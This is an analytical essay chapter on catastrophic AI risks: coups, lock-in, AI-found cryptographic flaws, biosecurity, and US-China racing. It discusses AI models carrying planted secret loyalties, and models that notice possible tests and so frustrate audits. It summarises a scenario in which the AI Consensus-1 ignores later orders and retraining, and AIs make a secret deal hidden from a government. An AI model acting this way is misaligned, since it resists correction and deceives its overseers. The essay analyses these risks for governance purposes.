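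Google DeepMind caught up in the autumn, which is one sign that the leading companies are close together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter because people disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter. If the leaders can change places within a few months, no company is likely to be years ahead of the others soon. But this evidence comes from products on sale, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing.

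How much a lead in AI matters depends on the type of coup. Exclusive access to an AI system gives a company little advantage if three competitors sell one just as good. A company that planted hidden loyalties in its AI would need customers in armies and ministries more than it needed the best model. A president with an obedient robot army would only have to overpower domestic resistance, and a rival company's better chatbot would not help the people resisting. Governments can also remove the competition, as in the slowdown ending, where the American government merges the companies. Close competition therefore protects people better against an ambitious company than against their own government.

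### Who controls Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its ownership structure as "novel". The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people whom it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It has five kinds of shares:

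| Shares | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Class F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other directors |
| Class A | The public and others, including the co-founders | The remaining 49.9% |
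| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

The arrangement protects the company well against outside investors. Nobody can gain control by buying Class A shares, and shareholders who want faster profits cannot replace the board. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but could give away 98% and still keep a say over the controlling vote.

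It also gives some protection against a single ambitious founder. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that founders such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta personally hold extra voting rights. At Anthropic, most of the co-founders have to agree on how to use their joint share. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three co-founders as members for 90 days. Four co-founders are presumably enough for a majority while all seven are members, and two would be enough if only three were left.

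The trust is supposed to be the main check on the founders, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by the trust's designers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an earlier safeguard for investors that let a supermajority of stockholders override the trustees, with the required majority growing as the technology became more powerful. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported less than three weeks before the filing that the trust's agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how anyone might dissolve the trust.

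It is also unclear whether the trustees would notice a plot. Four of the five seats are filled, and the trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic wants the trust to concentrate on extreme events and long-range issues, and does not expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions. But managers could prepare a seizure of power through such decisions, including what goes into the next model's training and who may use it before release. The trustees can dismiss directors, but that would no longer be enough to stop a plot if a model were secretly loyal to somebody else.

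OpenAI has a similar structure, in which a nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, Anthropic's version is better, but neither company has resolved the tension between mission and profit. A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's role, at least before the October filing, whereas OpenAI would have to ask state attorneys general to modify the agreement it made with them in October 2025. That gives public officials a say that they don't have in Anthropic's internal votes. A critic quoted by Fortune nevertheless expected that OpenAI might ask for changes if the structure got in the way of selling shares, and said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, is good at getting what he wants.

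A board's formal control of an AI company may mean little if the staff do not cooperate. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board could not run the company without its staff. If AI systems did most of the staff's work, a board could enforce such a decision more easily, but employees would also have much less power to stop a chief executive they saw planning something terrible.

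### Lock-in

Dictatorships have always ended eventually, because the ruler died, the guards changed sides, the people revolted, the economy failed or a foreign army invaded. AI could remove several of these ways out and lead to lock-in, where a set of rulers, rules or values becomes practically impossible to change. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a dictator who has a completely loyal AI security service and could replace even the supporters who helped in the coup. A revolt would be difficult to organise under constant surveillance, and a general strike would achieve nothing if machines did the work. AI systems could also keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death.

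The regime could last for centuries without being invulnerable. In a hypothetical example, a government with a 3% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 23 years. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 0.1%, the government would have an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years.

There are reasons to doubt that the first AI dictatorship would last forever, although even a few centuries would be bad enough. Foreign enemies would remain a danger unless one state already dominated the others. The regime would also have to keep its AI loyal through every upgrade, or stop upgrading and risk falling behind. Several rulers sharing power might turn on one another, as the members of the Oversight Committee might have done.

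People with good intentions could cause lock-in too. In the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a peace treaty. It ignores any later order or retraining that conflicts with the treaty, and both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1. The treaty is credible because neither side can cheat, but nobody can correct a mistake in it either. The AIs' real bargain, which the Chinese government never hears about, divides most of the resources of space between them within months of superintelligence arriving. Safer-4 is aligned with its American masters, but it plans to fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies before its masters have thought of wanting this. The committee has avoided deciding whether the rules should serve all of humanity or only Americans.

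People have tried to bind their successors before, with weaker tools. The United States Constitution forbade any amendment banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress banned the imports from January 1 of that year. If the drafters had set no end date and had had a machine to enforce the clause, later generations could not have changed it lawfully, and perhaps not even by breaking the law.

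Some early commitments may still be worthwhile. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that agreements to share power after the arrival of strong AI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A group that already controls a superintelligence has much less reason to sign one. A sensible compromise would be to fix the procedures for making decisions, with dates for reviewing them, and leave the decisions open for as long as possible.

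### What could stop a coup

Rival companies and leaks are both obstacles to a coup. Planting a hidden loyalty in a model today would probably involve several people with access to its training, and any of them could report it. This protection weakens as AI does more of the research and fewer people know what went into a model.

Slow adoption of AI may also protect against a coup. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to adopt a new technology, armies and ministries will depend on people long after AI could replace them, and a coup would fail much as the Soviet one did. This is a strong objection to predictions of a coup within a year or two. But Kokotajlo and colleagues expect fear of a rival power to make armies adopt AI much faster than other organisations. The best time to guard against a coup would be when a government buys AI systems, because afterwards it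 may depend on them.

Some proposed safeguards rely on AI systems refusing certain tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest training military AI to follow the law, testing extensively whether it would help with a coup, and having it leave real constitutional crises to human soldiers. AI systems that do AI research could refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of future systems. These safeguards depend on the training working and on someone being able to check that it has. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, but auditors already have trouble interpreting the behaviour of models that detect a possible test. An insider who planted a loyalty might also know what the auditors would look for.

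Other safeguards would still help if an audit missed something. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI could not reach all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill would spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. A company could require several people to approve each use of the most dangerous abilities, and keep logs that all of them can read. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that even a single national project should have detailed plans for responding to an internal power grab, and board-approved limits on the authority of AI systems that do research. Outsiders would need a part in any such plan, because it would be of little use if the people responsible for carrying it out were the ones grabbing power.

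Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to share their most capable systems with several groups, so that no faction has a monopoly. This would greatly reduce the danger from exclusive access, but it would also let more people use those systems to develop weapons.

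## Discoveries arriving before defences

A discovery can do enormous damage even if AI systems stay obedient and nobody seizes power. Someone only has to find a cheap way of causing harm before others have developed and installed a defence against it. If AI speeds up research, such discoveries could come in quick succession.

Cryptography went through a mild version of this in 2026. So far it has gone fairly well, partly for reasons that would not apply to a new disease.

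### What AI found in 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a digital signature to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. The two computers also agree on a secret key, which they use to scramble everything they send. The older systems for these jobs, such as RSA, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has built one, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working since 2016 to choose replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography.

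HAWK was one of the candidates. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as an experimental system for digital signatures, which prevent forgery rather than eavesdropping. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised the model on organising the project.

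Experts had thought that breaking the smallest version of HAWK would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same protection, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and the public on 28 July, and the designers withdrew the scheme within a week. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, called the episode encouraging because NIST holds these evaluations to find such flaws. HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody had to replace it.

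The same model also found a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. The attack does not affect the full cipher. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Anthropic expected checking such results to become a bottleneck. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system that people relied on, and by December it needed an answer.

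RSA can sign messages and protect secret keys. Its security depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number using Claude and idle graphics chips, the second record in just over two weeks. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that DeepMind's agents and the cryptographers working with them had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys and had cut the cost of forging 1024-bit signatures. Security experts have discouraged keys of this size for more than a decade, but some old systems still use them. Keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure.

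Several of NIST's replacement standards are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's next result was a quantum attack on some lattice problems of the kind these standards use. It gave the details to outside cryptographers, who published their opinion on 30 November as CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that security would grow much more slowly than people had believed if designers scaled the standards up in a certain way. The attack is useless for now against the standards as they are, because it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (a number with over 300 digits) to break even the smallest versions. The group recommended continuing the switch to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. But it expected someone to improve the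 attack soon, and urged NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics.

On 2 December, American officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). But the National Security Agency, which both spies on communications and protects the government's own, told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies backed faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A day later, NIST (2026) said it was still confident in the new standards.

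Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave some more detail on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had promptly told the government. They did not name the affected systems and are keeping their methods secret. They say that the new standards do not share the weaknesses. They now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

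Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a briefing and advised people to assume the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common older method. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2048-bit RSA. Both accounts may be right, since a weakness can justify replacing a system without providing a practical way to break it.

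### Why it has been manageable

As far as the public knows, only two companies made the discovery, both with unreleased models, so hardly anyone could have used it. But they found the weaknesses separately, within a few months of each other, which suggests that others will find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs are not the only ones. The HAWK attack cost about as much as a junior researcher's salary, which a criminal gang could afford if it had access to a suitable model. Secrecy has given defenders a head start, though nobody knows how long it will last.

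The discoverers also wanted to fix the problem. AI companies depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, so they had little reason to keep the weakness for themselves. A spy agency might have wanted to keep it secret so that it could read other people's messages. The American government has a formal process for weighing that advantage against public safety, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers it biased. He also criticises how the government handled the announcement. The experts who could have explained the danger kept quiet, and people who panic tend to spend money badly. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

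The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Soghoian thinks that telling AI labs to stop such work is unwise and would fail anyway. He is probably right if rivals can soon do the same research. If the rivals are far behind, a pause could still help, because fewer people would know something worth stealing. But the companies would then also stop looking for weaknesses in the replacements.

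The luckiest part was that replacements already existed. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA, and NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Engineers had been preparing for a quantum computer, but their work turned out to be useful against AI. If the same weaknesses had been found in 2014, there would have been no finished standard to recommend.

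New encryption protects only those who install it. An executive order in June gave American agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin. New encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read once they are able to. A diplomatic cable from 2020 might still be embarrassing or dangerous in 2030.

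### Why biology is harder

Software companies can send a repair to a billion devices in a few days, but immunising people takes longer. Chan and colleagues argue that attack and defence could both speed up in largely digital fields, but that biology favours attack. AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally well, yet a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture, transport and administer each dose of vaccine.

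Design accounted for little of the delay in getting Covid-19 vaccines to people. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. An AI that designed the vaccine in one minute would therefore have saved only a few days. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after trials that had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. At the end of 2021, almost two years after the sequence was published, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

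An outbreak can grow much faster than that. If infections doubled every four days, for example, 100 cases would become a million in less than eight weeks. Better trials and factories could greatly shorten the response, and AI might help with both, but building, testing and delivering something physical within eight weeks would still be hard.

Openness is also more dangerous in biology than in cryptography. Anthropic published a paper on the HAWK attack with working code, which was reasonable because nobody depended on HAWK and other cryptographers could check the result. Publishing instructions for a new pathogen would help an attacker at once, while defenders might need a year to use them. Scientists have made dangerous discoveries by accident before. Nielsen mentions researchers who made mousepox, a disease of mice, far more lethal, which led others to worry that the same could be done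 to smallpox.

The difficulty of laboratory work is part of what protects people at present. Someone can follow a written procedure exactly and still fail, because much of the skill lies in noticing that something has gone wrong. If AI supplied that skill, many more people could do dangerous work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial, run in the summer of 2025, of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells (68.8% succeeded,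 compared with 55.3%). None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

So the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. The trial can't exclude a smaller effect, because only about nine people finished the sequence, and the interval runs from a slight hindrance to more than double the chance of success. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill might gain much more. The models are also well over a year old now, and in about that time language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. AI has probably not improved as quickly at laboratory biology, because cryptography is unusually easy for it to practise, since a computer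 can check an attack at once. Even so, the 2025 result is weak evidence about the models of 2027.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom proposed a general theory of such dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefit and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black ones so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. They cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology.

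Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. They require enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industrial effort to produce, so only governments have made them. Nobody could have been sure of this before physicists had done the work. If people could have set off a nuclear explosion with materials from a hardware shop, cities might not have survived for long.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. The condition has three features:

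- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | "Easy nukes" |
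| Type-2a | Powerful states gain strong reasons to use destructive weapons, such as the advantage of striking first | "Safe first strike" |
| Type-2b | Very many people each have a reason to do slight harm, which adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming" |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people cause devastation by accident | "Surprising strangelets", exotic particles that might convert ordinary matter |

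An easily made pathogen would be a Type-1 vulnerability. The cryptographic discoveries resemble one because they could give a few people a great deal of power, but gradually replacing encryption, however expensive, would be far less harmful than the death of 15% of humanity.

Centuries of invention have not produced a technology that destroyed civilisation. This is some evidence that few or no such technologies are possible, but it mainly applies to the kinds of technology people have already tried. Faster research doesn't necessarily change the proportion of discoveries that are this dangerous. It could mean making the same discoveries in less time. Research also produces defences, and if enough beneficial discoveries come quickly, they could make a later technology harmless that would have been catastrophic without them.

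### The arithmetic of many actors

A Type-1 vulnerability does not require many malicious people. Suppose that n people are capable of causing a disaster and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster that year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10,000 people are capable and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, then P = 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over ten years, the chance is about 63%. The individual probability in the following table is always 1 in 100,000:

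| Capable people | Chance of disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of p. It covers accidents as well as malice, and must allow for the many attempts that fail. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money and trained scientists, and wanted to kill on a huge scale. The attack killed more than a dozen people, and the cult's attempts at biological weapons killed nobody. People who want to destroy the world are also rare among those with the patience to become good at biology, so the first thousand capable people may be much less dangerous on average than the next hundred thousand.

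That last point is a reason to worry about AI in particular. If AI does the difficult parts, people no longer need years of training alongside colleagues who might notice something odd, so both n and the average p could rise.

By the same formula, a defence against 10,000 capable people would have to reduce p a hundredfold to lower the yearly risk from 9.5% to 0.1%, for example by stopping 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Limiting the number of capable people to 100 would have the same effect. Most real proposals try to do some of both.

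### Whether aligned AI would remove the danger

Nielsen warns of a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap set of instructions that an ordinary person or small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks that people will probably discover some eventually if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He argues that aligning AI would not prevent this, because its users may intend harm, or may simply want to understand nature and learn something that a third person can misuse.

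The cryptographic findings of 2026 fit this argument well. The models found weaknesses because researchers had asked them to look, and the danger came entirely from what people might do with that knowledge.

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards keep n small as long as every sufficiently capable model has them. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with modest resources can retrain it to stop refusing. Armies and security services may also want models that refuse nothing.

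An aligned superintelligence could recognise dangerous lines of research early and decline to pursue them, or warn people about them. People have sometimes shown similar restraint. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before scientists discovered nuclear fission, and tried to keep the idea secret. Physicists still built the bomb because governments at war wanted it. An AI's restraint would help only if its owners accepted it and no competitor offered a system that would do the research, so this kind of safety depends on institutions at least as much as on the AI.

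The weak point in Nielsen's case is his claim that recipes for ruin exist. He offers no detailed argument for it and admits that his belief rests largely on intuition. He thinks physicists and chemists tend to share this intuition because they have a sense of how much is still to be discovered in matter, and that many economists don't share it. He gives three reasons why a detailed argument is hard to make. If people can describe a route to catastrophe today, finding it doesn't take a superhuman mind. A convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe. And sensible people hesitate to publish a workable plan for ending the world. These are fair explanations for the lack of evidence, but someone who was wrong about the danger could give the same ones.

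### Building the defence first

Whether a discovery is disastrous depends partly on what people have already invented. Nielsen points out that a pathogen may be deadly to one population and harmless to an immune one, and that long-range missiles would matter less in a world that had built an effective missile shield first. This suggests speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, a policy Bostrom calls differential technological development.

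Post-quantum cryptography is a good example of preparing defences early. Cryptographers identified the threat decades ahead, a public agency organised the work, and the new standards were finished before AI found weaknesses in the old systems. In biology, some defences would work even against diseases that nobody has seen yet. Clean indoor air and stocks of good masks reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, whichever virus causes them. Routine sequencing of waste water could reveal an unknown outbreak weeks earlier. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are asking for. People can put all of these defences in place before an attack, rather than having to produce a vaccine while a virus spreads.

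Defences can be slow to deploy even after they have been developed, as the migration to post-quantum cryptography has shown. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than a hundred companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The likely targets included hospitals and water treatment plants, which often run old software and have few staff to replace it. AI may find and repair flaws as fast as attackers can exploit them, but hospital staff still have to install the repairs.

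The first defence also does not always last. The lattice result appeared less than a week before the government told everyone to move quickly to standards based largely on lattices. CIRG advises organisations to combine methods that rest on different mathematics and to build systems that let them quickly swap one method for another. It also wants AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break and how hard they tried, because a failed attack by a very capable model is some of the best evidence that a defence is sound.

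Some recipes may be impossible to defend against, even with preparation. Nielsen calls these "dominant". His clearest example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He considers this implausible and worries more about self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to keep people from discovering or using it. Bostrom's remedies are far more effective policing, including surveillance, and stronger global governance, both of which would bring their own dangers.

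## A race between the United States and China

Stronger global governance would depend above all on the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and do not trust each other. Many Americans say the two countries are in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues argue that such a race would be dangerous in three ways: the United States could lose, the race could start a war (perhaps a nuclear one), or people could lose control of the AI, in which case neither country would have won.

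Governments faced the first two dangers in earlier arms races, but no earlier weapon could have taken power from both sides. Governments that fear being overtaken have a reason to hurry, even though the danger of losing control is a reason to slow down.

### Why miscalculation is likely

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another into doing the same, which leaves both less safe. This can happen even if neither wants a war. If the United States builds a huge data centre to avoid falling behind, Chinese planners can't be sure that the Americans will use it only for defence, so they have to plan for the worst.

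Accurate information can calm such fears. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that it had only a handful. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike missiles, "escapes easy counting". A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model running inside it, and the same chips can be used for chatbots or for weapons design. METR could not find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities even when it could test the model directly, and a foreign spy agency would usually have much less information.

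Displaying a missile may persuade an enemy to back down, but a secret way into the enemy's computers is useful only while it stays secret. A government might therefore enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, and two states could go to war with each believing that it would probably win. Their leaders would also have less time to think if both armies used fast, automated weapons.

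They might then let AI make some decisions, even nuclear ones. Several countries have given assurances that they won't, but a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack could be tempted. Some analysts think that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would stop even a superintelligence from doing this. He may well be right, but a government that feared for its deterrent might still be quicker to fire.

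Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would start a war just to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But people who want to win the race usually believe the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If that is true, the country in second place has a strong reason to stop the leader by force. A conflict could easily begin over Taiwan, which China claims and which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

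### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, used a simple model to show how a race could lead sensible people to take enormous risks. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
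- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

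s = μ / (e × n)

chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, cutting corners never pays and everyone takes full precautions.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. The two teams gain nothing by taking this risk, because each wins half the time, just as it would if both were perfectly safe. But if one team became more careful alone, the other would be more likely to win.

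Knowing more about the competition can make things worse. The model gives these chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. That brings the scores closer together, so a stronger team also gains more by cutting safety. If everyone's capability is public, the most safety the leader can keep is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e. The average lead is one third, so with an enmity of 1, the average safety is also one third.

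The percentages are only illustrations. The model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are, although real developers disagree about this and the most optimistic may take the biggest risks. It also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, and that nobody steals a rival's work, attacks it or signs an agreement. In the model, more precautions always mean less speed, but an army has its own reasons to want AI that follows orders. The model also caps enmity at 1, so it leaves out people who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed roughly that preference.

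The result about information also does not justify secrecy between governments. Ignorance reduces the risk of an accident in the model, but the model leaves out war, which uncertainty about a rival's strength can cause. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs. Reducing enmity looks like a better aim, because it lowers the risk in every row of the table.

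### Threatening a rival's AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using deterrence to stop a race. They fear that officials would accept even a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. States that expected this response would have little reason to try.

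The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that AI projects are currently easy targets because their data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most companies have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile.

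MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, splits the prediction into three parts, taking the United States as the leader:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70% likely).
2. It then does enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months (60%, if the first part holds).
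3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%, if the first two hold).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one person's guesses, but they show how much has to go right. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz adds that each side must be confident that the other takes superintelligence seriously and would act on its threats. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

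A common criticism is that there is no clear red line. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a country could expand its AI projects gradually and never give its rivals an obvious moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. They also argue that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the limit.

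Vagueness probably deters the most blatant acts, but it works less well for the automation of research, which companies are already doing gradually. By August, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. It is hard to say whether a rival should attack when that share reaches 50% or 90%, and its spies would first have to find out the figure.

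Developers could also make their projects harder to hit by moving data centres underground or spreading a training run over many sites. Computing is still very concentrated, so this would take time and money. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want governments to limit this hardening. Delaney suggests that governments might even avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and would not need to bomb the projects. The same security gaps could also help a criminal gang steal the model.

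Hardening also gives a state a reason to strike early, before its rival's data centres are safe from attack. Poor intelligence could lead a state to attack a harmless project, and one with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that agreed warnings, inspections and limited early steps would reduce them. The dangers do exist without MAIM, but defining sabotage as self-defence could make governments more willing to use it. The inspections that make the policy safer also require much of the cooperation that the rivals lack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards that cooperation, perhaps eventually towards a verified agreement like the one *AI 2040* proposes.

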